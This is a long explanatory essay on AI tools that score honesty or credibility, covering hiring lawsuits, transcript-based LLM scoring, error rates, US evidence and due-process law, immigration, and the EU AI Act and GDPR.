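The JPMorgan case depended on what the employer used the interview for. In the ruling of 22 October 2025, quoted in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), the judge accepted that a HireVue interview could be a lie detector test if an employer used it as one. He wrote that an IQ test could be one too if an employer believed that people with certain scores were deceitful. But employers can use HireVue's scores for many purposes, and Saint Cyr had given no specific reason to think JPMorgan used them to judge truthfulness. An appeals court panel also appeared doubtful about his claim at a hearing in July 2026, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*.

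On 18 February, a federal judge let Justin Korn's lawsuit against Amazon continue, without deciding the case (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker’s Lie Detector AI Claims*). Amazon had told applicants taking its "workstyle assessment" that it looked for suspicious behaviour, such as attempts to "plagiarize, fabricate, or use outside assistance". HR Dive reports that because of this wording, the judge found it plausible that the assessment was a lie detector test. Two weeks earlier, a Massachusetts judge had dismissed a suit against AT&T, rejecting the idea that telling applicants to answer honestly turns an assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*).

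A test based on purpose is sensible in principle, since almost any interview question reveals something about honesty, but in practice it favours employers who don't disclose that they are screening for it. Amazon's warning gave applicants useful information, but it also gave Korn the basis for his case. An applicant who was scored for honesty without being told may need evidence to start a lawsuit and have no way to get it without suing.

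The notice requirement might have helped, but courts have made it hard to enforce. After the Baker settlement, Baker's lawyers filed two new suits against retailers over missing notices, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). In *Judge*, Murphy (2025) reports that a state judge in consolidated suits of this kind ruled that applicants must show some tangible harm. The retailers in that case said they had not used lie detectors.

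### From a recorded answer to a ranking

A current system can score an interview from a transcript, without analysing faces or tone. Speech recognition software first turns the recording into text. The employer or vendor supplies a rubric describing what a poor, average or excellent answer contains. A language model is given the rubric, the question and the transcript, and it scores each trait, often with a short justification. Ordinary software then combines the scores and ranks the applicants.

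Suppose the rubric covers problem-solving (*p*), communication (*c*) and integrity (*i*), each scored from 1 to 5, and the employer chooses these weights:

Total = 0.5*p* + 0.3*c* + 0.2*i*

An applicant who scores 4 on everything has a total of 4.0, and one who scores 3 for integrity and 4 on everything else has 3.8. If 500 people apply and a recruiter looks at the top 20, many applicants near the cut-off will have almost the same total, so that one point for integrity could decide who gets a second interview.

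The integrity score rates an applicant's description of honest behaviour, not whether the description is true. Someone who invents a moving story about reporting a dishonest manager may satisfy the rubric better than someone who truthfully says that nothing like that has ever happened to them.

Software can also compare an interview with the applicant's CV. If the CV lists three years in a job and the applicant says "about two", the model may flag a discrepancy. Flagging this is easier to defend than judging character because a recruiter can ask the applicant about it. The applicant may have spent the third year on parental leave, but nobody will ask if the discrepancy only lowers a score.

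The newest checks look for applicants who are getting help or are not who they claim to be. A program might compare an applicant's face with an identity document, detect that an answer was pasted in, or estimate whether AI wrote it. Long pauses and repeated glances to one side might mean that the applicant is reading from another screen, or just that the applicant is thinking or has a second monitor.

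### Why employers want the checks

Employers do face fraud by job applicants. The US has prosecuted people who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. An interviewer who has never met the applicant in person may not notice if a different person turns up for work.

Employers and applicants now both use AI routinely. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers' software scores and rejects CVs before a person reads them, while applicants use AI to tailor their CVs and cover letters to the job. A polished letter is therefore weaker evidence about the applicant. Recruiters also have little time to investigate. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, notes that US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026 without a matching rise in hiring, and expects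 recruiters to have less time for each list of candidates.

Like a lie detector, a fraud check will mostly flag honest people if fraud is rare. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 67 people, of whom only 18 (27%) are impostors. A recruiter can settle most suspicions about identity with a short live call and a look at a document, but an applicant accused of using AI to write an answer has no similar way to disprove it.

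Amazon warned that suspicious behaviour could affect an applicant's future applications to the company as well as the current one, so a mistaken flag may do lasting harm. An honest person who applies five times, with an independent 5% risk of a mistaken flag each time, has about a 23% chance of being flagged at least once.

### Whether the scores are any good

To test an integrity score, an employer would have to compare it with applicants' later conduct, such as confirmed theft or falsified records. That is difficult because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have behaved. Serious misconduct is also uncommon, and employers do not discover all of it. Comparing the software's scores with recruiters' scores is much easier, but it shows only whether the software reproduces the recruiters' opinions.

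Judging whether an individual answer is true is a separate task, and the language models that Markowitz and Levine tested were poor at it. How often the models judged people truthful also depended heavily on the instructions. Ranking applicants would reduce this problem, because a prompt that lowers everyone's honesty score equally leaves their order unchanged. With a fixed pass mark, the same prompt could cause more applicants to fail. Neither method helps if the model gives some kinds of people lower scores than others for equally honest answers.

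People are barely better than chance at spotting lies, so human interviewers set a low standard for comparison. An interviewer may also ask a likeable applicant easier questions. Research on hiring has long favoured structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Software makes this format easy to follow, which is a good reason to use it for scoring job-related answers, but this does not show that it can recognise an honest person.

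Speech recognition can put some applicants at a disadvantage before the scoring begins. If it turns "I wouldn't cover for him" into "I would cover for him", the model will assess the opposite of what the applicant said. If it gets 5% of words wrong for one speaker and 20% for another with a less familiar accent, the transcript of a 150-word answer will contain seven or eight errors for the first speaker and 30 for the second. Most will be harmless, but the second applicant has four times as many chances of a damaging one.

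A stammer, deafness or a condition that slows speech can also lead to a faulty transcript. People working in a second language may use AI to correct their grammar and then be suspected of not writing the answer at all. An employer could measure the effects of accent and speech disability by having people with different accents and speech disabilities read the same answers aloud, then comparing the transcripts, scores and flags. Since the words would be identical, any consistent gap would come from the software.

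### State rules at the end of 2026

The newest state laws regulate automated decisions in general, and Colorado has the most detailed one. Its governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never came into force.

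Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), employers must tell applicants when software will materially influence a hiring decision. They must explain the software's role within 30 days of rejecting an applicant. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, such as a wrong employment date, and ask for a human review, which the employer must offer if commercially reasonable. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant could not demand a change to a low integrity score.

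The law also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, including identity verification. An employer might claim that flagging AI-written answers is fraud prevention, and that it therefore owes the applicant no explanation. The wording is unclear, because the exclusion ends with "controls required under state or federal law", and no law requires an employer to check whether an applicant wrote an answer unaided. The law also doesn't cover tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, without a score or recommendation, although a summary can distort what someone said.

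Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. According to Staney, if a decision-maker saw an applicant's score, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker examined other substantial information and had the time, expertise and authority to disagree. A record of decisions that went against the software also counts. Such a record is weak evidence of careful review, since the judges in the lie-detection experiments often overruled the software without improving accuracy.

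Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft presumption went beyond the statute. The Chamber also wanted at least 12 months to comply and an estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. Employers face little immediate risk. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were not yet final and that a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

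California's new rules also start on 1 January 2027 but are easier to avoid. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and to software that substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't cover the software if a recruiter understands the score, considers it with other relevant information and has the power to reject it. In Colorado, the law is presumed to apply if the same recruiter even glances at the score.

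Employers covered by the California rules must generally let applicants opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. There is an exception for software used only to assess whether someone can do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A test of programming skill fits this exception much more clearly than an integrity score does.

Elsewhere the rules are narrower. An amendment to Illinois's Human Rights Act covering AI in employment has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. Connecticut has joined California, Colorado and New York City in requiring employers to disclose some uses of AI, and Massachusetts may follow (Nutter, 2026, *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits*). One of Connecticut's new duties, in force since 1 October, concerns layoffs, not hiring (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).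 States have continued to pass such laws despite a warning from President Trump not to regulate AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*).

Rejected applicants may also be able to sue the companies that sell the software. An employment lawyer told Giella that courts were letting claims against vendors proceed, as in a case against Workday, but that employers remained responsible for the outcome. Colorado's law gives applicants no new right to sue, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The older Massachusetts law lets applicants sue over a lie detector test, and Baker's complaint sought at least $500 for each violation.

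## What courts and regulators require

American courts began rejecting lie detectors in 1923, 65 years before Congress restricted their use in hiring. A jury had convicted James Frye of murder after the trial judge refused to let his lawyers call William Marston, a psychologist who had taken Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. It held that experts could testify about a scientific technique only if the technique had gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's had not.

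### Why juries rarely hear lie-detector evidence

Most American courts came to apply the *Frye* test of general acceptance, and some state courts still do. In 1993 the Supreme Court held, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced it with a test of reliability. A federal judge now asks whether anyone has properly tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether standards control its use. General acceptance still counts, but a method can pass without it. Under Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, the side offering the evidence must show that the evidence is more likely than not to be reliable.

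Several federal appeals courts have dropped their automatic bans on polygraph evidence, and New Mexico admits it under certain conditions. Elsewhere judges have mostly continued to exclude it, and courts have been no more willing to admit newer methods. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud, had a company scan his brain while he answered questions about his billing. One scan suggested that he was truthful and a second that he was lying. The company attributed the second result to tiredness, scanned him again and declared him truthful. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the decision to keep this evidence from the jury, partly because nobody knew how often the method was wrong outside the laboratory.

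The Supreme Court's main ruling on polygraph evidence is *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant in drug investigations, passed a polygraph test in which he denied using drugs. A urine sample he had given a few days earlier then tested positive for methamphetamine. Military rules banned all polygraph evidence, so he could not use his polygraph result at his court-martial. He argued that the ban violated his right to present a defence. The Court upheld it by eight votes to one, because scientists did not agree that the polygraph was reliable.

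Justice Clarence Thomas also reasoned that judging credibility belongs to the jury. He quoted an earlier ruling that "the jury is the lie detector", and worried that jurors would defer to an expert who seemed to have scientific proof of a lie. Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues thought it went too far, and Kennedy also noted that the government was inconsistent in relying on polygraphs for security decisions while stressing their inaccuracy in court.

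The disagreement would become important if AI lie detectors improved. On Thomas's view, a very accurate machine would threaten the jury's role even more, since jurors would have more reason to defer to it. On Kennedy's view, the case for excluding its results would weaken as its error rate fell. *Scheffer* allows a ban on lie-detector evidence but doesn't require one. Frye, Semrau and Scheffer were all defendants who wanted to use a favourable result, so a ban can keep out evidence that might clear someone as well as evidence that might convict them.

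### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when a lay witness reports a program's output. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer who testified that a chatbot had labeled a witness as lying would face more obstacles, because courts generally don't let one witness tell the jury that another is lying.

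The committee that drafts federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. (It is unrelated to the military's polygraph ban, which has the same number.) The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The response was mixed, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Some commenters saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

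The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, then rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence". A party offering AI output would have to notify the other side, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof might be enough, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

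A verdict on truthfulness would have trouble meeting these requirements. VeriPol's developers had tested it only on closed robbery cases like those it learned from. A prompted model's verdict can change with the instructions, so the party offering it as evidence would need to validate the exact instructions used, testing them on statements that resemble the disputed one and are already known to be true or false.

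In May 2026 the committee decided not to republish the revised draft for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technology experts that autumn and scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Federal judges must therefore rely on the existing rules.

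Bellin instead proposes extending the hearsay rule to AI statements. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court to prove that it was true. Exceptions would let in the more trustworthy AI statements. The rules committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But that is also a reason to keep an AI's accusation from a jury, and Bellin's proposal would at least put the burden on whoever wanted to repeat it.

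### Judges who use AI themselves

Evidence rules control what the parties show a judge, but judges may also use chatbots themselves. The US federal courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that warned judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts the use of AI to summarise long texts, but makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own names. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the council updated its guidelines in October to help the federal judiciary with AI tools and deepfakes.

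A judge who gave a chatbot a transcript and asked whether the witness was lying would be letting it make part of the decision and relying on evidence that neither side had seen or could challenge. Asking the chatbot to list the dates in two statements is easier to defend, because the judge can check each date against the transcript.

### An undisclosed flag on a benefits claim

Most officials who judge truthfulness work outside the courts, where the rules of evidence are looser or don't apply. In the United States, the Constitution still forbids the government to take away "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. Benefits that someone already receives count as property, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether benefits that someone has only applied for do too. The due process requirement binds only the government, so it does not help a customer whose private insurer flags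 a theft claim.

The standard test for how much process is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The Court weighed three things:

1. the interest at stake for the person,
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of it, and the probable value of more safeguards,
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

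The Court ruled against Eldridge because he could have a full hearing later and the decision on his benefits depended mostly on medical reports, which it considered fairly objective. It contrasted his case with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. Welfare decisions often depend on whether officials believe the recipient, and the Court in *Goldberg* thought written submissions were a very poor basis for deciding that.

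Suppose a welfare office runs software on transcripts of its annual phone reviews. The software flags a mother's statement that she lives alone, and the office stops her payments. In its letter, the office tells her only that her account was unreliable.

Her interest is strong because the payments cover food and rent, and a later refund will not undo an eviction. A wealthier person who lost a small tax credit would have a weaker case.

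The risk of error depends on what the office does with the flag. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recipients lie in their reviews, and the software is right 74% of the time for both liars and honest people, about average for text classifiers. It will flag 37 liars and 247 honest people. If the office stops payments on the flag alone, 87% of the people it cuts off will be honest. The risk is much lower if the office first checks the tenancy records and finds a partner on the lease, because it has then used the flag for little more than choosing a file to examine.

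More safeguards would help for the same reason. The office could tell the mother which statement raised suspicion and let her answer before it stopped her payments. She might explain that the man she mentioned is her brother, who visits at weekends. If this step cleared four in five of the honest people flagged, about 198 of them would keep their payments.

The government's burden looks manageable. Half-hour calls to all 284 people would take 142 hours, less than four weeks' work for one employee. If everyone receives $500 a month, waiting a month to stop payments would send at most $18,500 to the 37 liars, whereas stopping them at once would withhold $123,500 from honest households. The risk that disclosure teaches people how to beat the software is a reason to keep the program's weights confidential, but it does not justify hiding the statement that the recipient is supposed to explain.

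On these figures the mother should win, though a court might not require the office to mention AI. If the letter gave the two statements that seemed to conflict, she could respond to them regardless of how the office had found them. If the only reason was a score, she could not respond unless the office disclosed the score and what it was based on. An agency that cites specific facts therefore has a stronger defence than one that relies on a general judgment of credibility. The British barristers' argument about undisclosed asylum summaries is harder to answer by citing specific facts, because a summary can shape a decision without appearing among its reasons.

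Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases, which often arose because a claimant's information differed from an employer's. The system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a due process lawsuit over the system proceed, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a related case.

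### Where immigration law gives less protection

The *Mathews* test protects some immigrants more than others. People in the United States who face deportation have a right to due process, and courts often use the test to decide what that right includes. People stopped at the border have much less protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a Sri Lankan asylum seeker caught about 25 yards inside the country had only the procedural rights Congress had given him. If software flagged such a person's first interview, a court would probably not weigh the three *Mathews* factors. Visa applicants abroad can seldom get a court to review a refusal.

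Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, a US immigration judge may disbelieve an asylum applicant because of any inconsistency, even one that is not central to the claim. In the British memory study, honest refugees changed peripheral details more than central ones. Software that finds every small discrepancy between a form, an interview and a hearing would therefore give a sceptical judge many lawful reasons to refuse honest applicants.

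The applicant has a legal right to examine the evidence against them. That right should cover an AI result that the government's lawyer presents, but it probably doesn't cover a flag that led an officer to refer the case to court if nobody relied on the flag in court.

### What the EU bans and what it calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Guidance from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives monitoring police officers' fatigue as an example of the exception. The Commission also considers that the ban protects job applicants, which would prevent an employer from using software to infer nervousness from a candidate's face or voice.

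A seller of lie detectors might try to avoid the ban in two ways. It could offer software that scores only a transcript, which falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition because the definition requires biometric data, such as faces and voices. It could also claim to detect lying directly, without inferring an emotion. That argument is weaker for a face or voice tool, because the definition also covers inferring intentions.

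Outside workplaces and schools, the Act regulates lie detectors without banning them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that police use "as polygraphs or similar tools". The entry for migration, asylum and border control, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has the same phrase. The list also includes AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, helps authorities examine asylum applications, filters job applicants or helps judges interpret facts.

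The policing and migration entries cover only uses that EU or national law already allows. Even though lie detectors are on the list, a police or border agency therefore needs a separate legal basis to use one, as iBorderCtrl's own planners recognised.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives a broad range of examples, including software that gives a border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator" during an interview, software that assesses the plausibility of an asylum applicant's story, and accent analysis that suggests where an applicant comes from, like the German system. For policing, the service desk includes tools that judge a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements. VeriPol, which the Spanish police dropped soon after the Act became law, is the kind of tool that would probably fall under one of the two policing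 entries.

Insurers get more freedom. The Act lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not claims handling. Software that scored the wording of a car-theft claim would probably not be high-risk. A voice stress analyser might be, because the Act separately lists emotion recognition.

### What high-risk status demands

The developer of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable and representative data, document how it works and ensure that it keeps logs. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. For most of the uses discussed here, developers certify their own compliance. A public authority that uses the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights and assign trained staff to oversee it. People affected by a decision can generally ask for a clear explanation of the system's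 role in it.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a lie detector and requires only that its accuracy be "appropriate". This might exclude every existing lie detector, since a tool seems inappropriate for deciding whom to protect if most of the people it flags are honest. But the developer judges this first, and could argue that 74% accuracy is appropriate for a tool that only suggests further questions.

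### Is a summariser or a chatbot covered?

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. It does not exempt systems that profile people, which includes automated evaluation of their reliability or behaviour. According to a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission takes the view in draft guidelines that human involvement, even in making the final decision, does not stop a system from being high-risk, and that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

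For asylum, the service desk exempts transcription, translation and "neutral summaries" that do not suggest outcomes. A system loses the exemption if it assesses credibility, links the applicant's statements to the law or introduces elements that the applicant never mentioned. A British-style summariser would therefore usually be exempt if an EU country used it as intended. (The Act does not apply to the Home Office's own use in Britain.)

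The condition about new elements is hard to apply to a tool that makes mistakes. A summary that moves a beating from one detention to another adds something the applicant never said. A regulator who considered only the tool's intended purpose might still exempt it, because the developer intended accurate summaries. If the regulator considered what the tool actually does, it might refuse the exemption, especially if a fifth of the summaries failed inspection. Considering what the tool does protects applicants better, because a tool that often changes their accounts does more than prepare the file.

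A similarly fine distinction applies to software that compares statements. If an applicant said "March" in one interview and "June" in another, the software is exempt if it only marks the different words, but high-risk if it labels the difference a credibility concern.

A general chatbot is not high-risk just because somebody could ask it whether a person is lying, since its developer did not intend that use. But an organisation that repurposes a general AI system for a use listed as high-risk takes on the developer's duties, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* explains. An asylum office that gave its staff a standard prompt for judging truthfulness would have to document, test and certify the resulting system. Responsibility is less clear if one caseworker does this on a private account against the office's rules, and the office might never find out.

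The European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines*. The draft's guidance on summaries and chatbots could still change.

### Late deadlines and a closed register

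The European Union's ban on emotion inference has applied since 2 February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A border agency that introduced a lie detector in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before the main duties applied.

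Developers must also register high-risk systems in an EU database. The public can search most of it, but entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and national authorities can see. Police have some reason to keep their methods secret, but the closed section also keeps asylum applicants and their lawyers from seeing that tools exist which may have influenced a refusal.

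Developers who claim an exemption must also register, but since the 2026 amendments they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the database. They must still document those reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* reports that the registration duty formally kept its original date of 2 August 2026. This is odd because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

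### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, certain contracts, and laws that authorise the decision with safeguards. A separate directive sets similar rules for the police.

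The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for an agency to argue that it satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

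The same reasoning could apply to a truthfulness score. Whether it does would depend on how officials respond to the score, which can vary between offices using the same software. In the experiment with weekend plans, judges who had asked for the classifier's advice followed most of its accusations, while those who were shown it without asking rejected most of them. An office whose staff behaved like the first group would struggle to show that people made the decisions. However, a high rate of agreement would not prove that the software made them, since officials may have had independent evidence for the same conclusions.

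People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court explained this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much to disclose to her.

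A simple classifier could meet this standard. VeriPol's operators could in principle have calculated how much the word "insurance" raised a score. With a prompted model, an office could remove a hesitation from the statement or correct its grammar, then run it again and see whether the verdict changed. Asking the model for an explanation would be less useful, because the explanation may not match what produced the verdict.

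### Sexual histories and ink blots

The Court's asylum rulings may restrict lie detectors more than either the AI Act or the GDPR does. *A, B and C* (2014) concerned three men who sought asylum in the Netherlands because they feared persecution for being gay, and whom the Dutch authorities did not believe. One offered to take a test to prove his sexuality, and another submitted a film of himself having sex with a man. The Court held that officials could not accept such evidence, even from a willing applicant, because it violated human dignity and could pressure others to provide it. Officials also could not ask for details of sexual practices, rely only on stereotypes, or disbelieve someone merely for not mentioning his sexuality at the first opportunity.

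*F* (2018) concerned a practice closer to automated lie detection. Hungarian officials found no fundamental contradictions in a Nigerian man's account of being gay, but rejected his asylum claim after a psychologist reported that personality tests, which included interpreting ink blots and drawing a person in the rain, did not confirm his sexuality. The Court allowed officials to consult experts, but held that they could not base a decision on an expert's report alone or treat it as binding, and that the expert's methods had to be reliable by the standards of the international scientific community. The Court also doubted that consent to the tests was freely given, since refusing them could harm the man's claim.

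AI lie detectors have similar weaknesses. Their accuracy is poor or unproven, and an applicant who depends on the state's protection can hardly refuse to take part. Scoring an existing transcript is far less intrusive than questioning someone about sex or probing their personality, but that doesn't make the score more reliable. The Court would probably extend *F* to AI lie detectors, though it has not yet ruled on one and *F* concerned tests of sexuality.

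EU asylum law also requires officials to let applicants explain apparent contradictions. A tool that only lists differences between statements can support that conversation.

### Should governments ban these tools?

The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban emotion recognition by employers, schools, police and border authorities. Governments did not accept the wider ban, so the final AI Act prohibits it only for employers and schools. A webcam tool that assesses a job applicant's nervousness is therefore illegal. One that analyses an asylum applicant's face can be lawful if a national law permits it and its developer completes the paperwork, even though the asylum applicant usually has more to lose and less freedom to withdraw.

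Supporters of a ban can argue that regulation suits tools that work and can be made safer. Documentation can't help a tool detect lies if people's faces and word choices don't reveal them. Compliance may make a poor tool seem more respectable, since a company could advertise that it meets European standards. Experiments suggest that human oversight is a weak remedy, and the closed register makes outside scrutiny difficult.

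The case for regulating these tools rather than banning them rests partly on the weaknesses of human judgment. Unaided people are poor at spotting lies, and asylum judges can differ enormously in how often they grant claims. If a tool ever made fewer mistakes than officials do, a ban would leave honest people more likely to be disbelieved. Regulation also requires developers to measure accuracy, and a ban could discourage research that might improve it. This argument is weaker for asylum, where officials seldom learn which applicants told the truth.

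A ban worded to cover any software that helps to assess credibility could also do harm, because it might prevent an officer from using software to check whether an interpreter translated a date correctly. The Commission's examples suggest a workable boundary between software that gives an opinion on truthfulness and software that shows an official two passages to compare. On present evidence, governments have good reason to ban the first kind in official decisions and regulate the second. They could still allow trials with volunteers whose claims would not be affected, and reconsider the ban if a tool performed well on statements that investigators had independently verified.

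Either policy would still be difficult to enforce. An inspector can examine a system that an agency has bought, but an official with a transcript and a phone can get a chatbot's opinion in seconds and leave no trace of it in the file.
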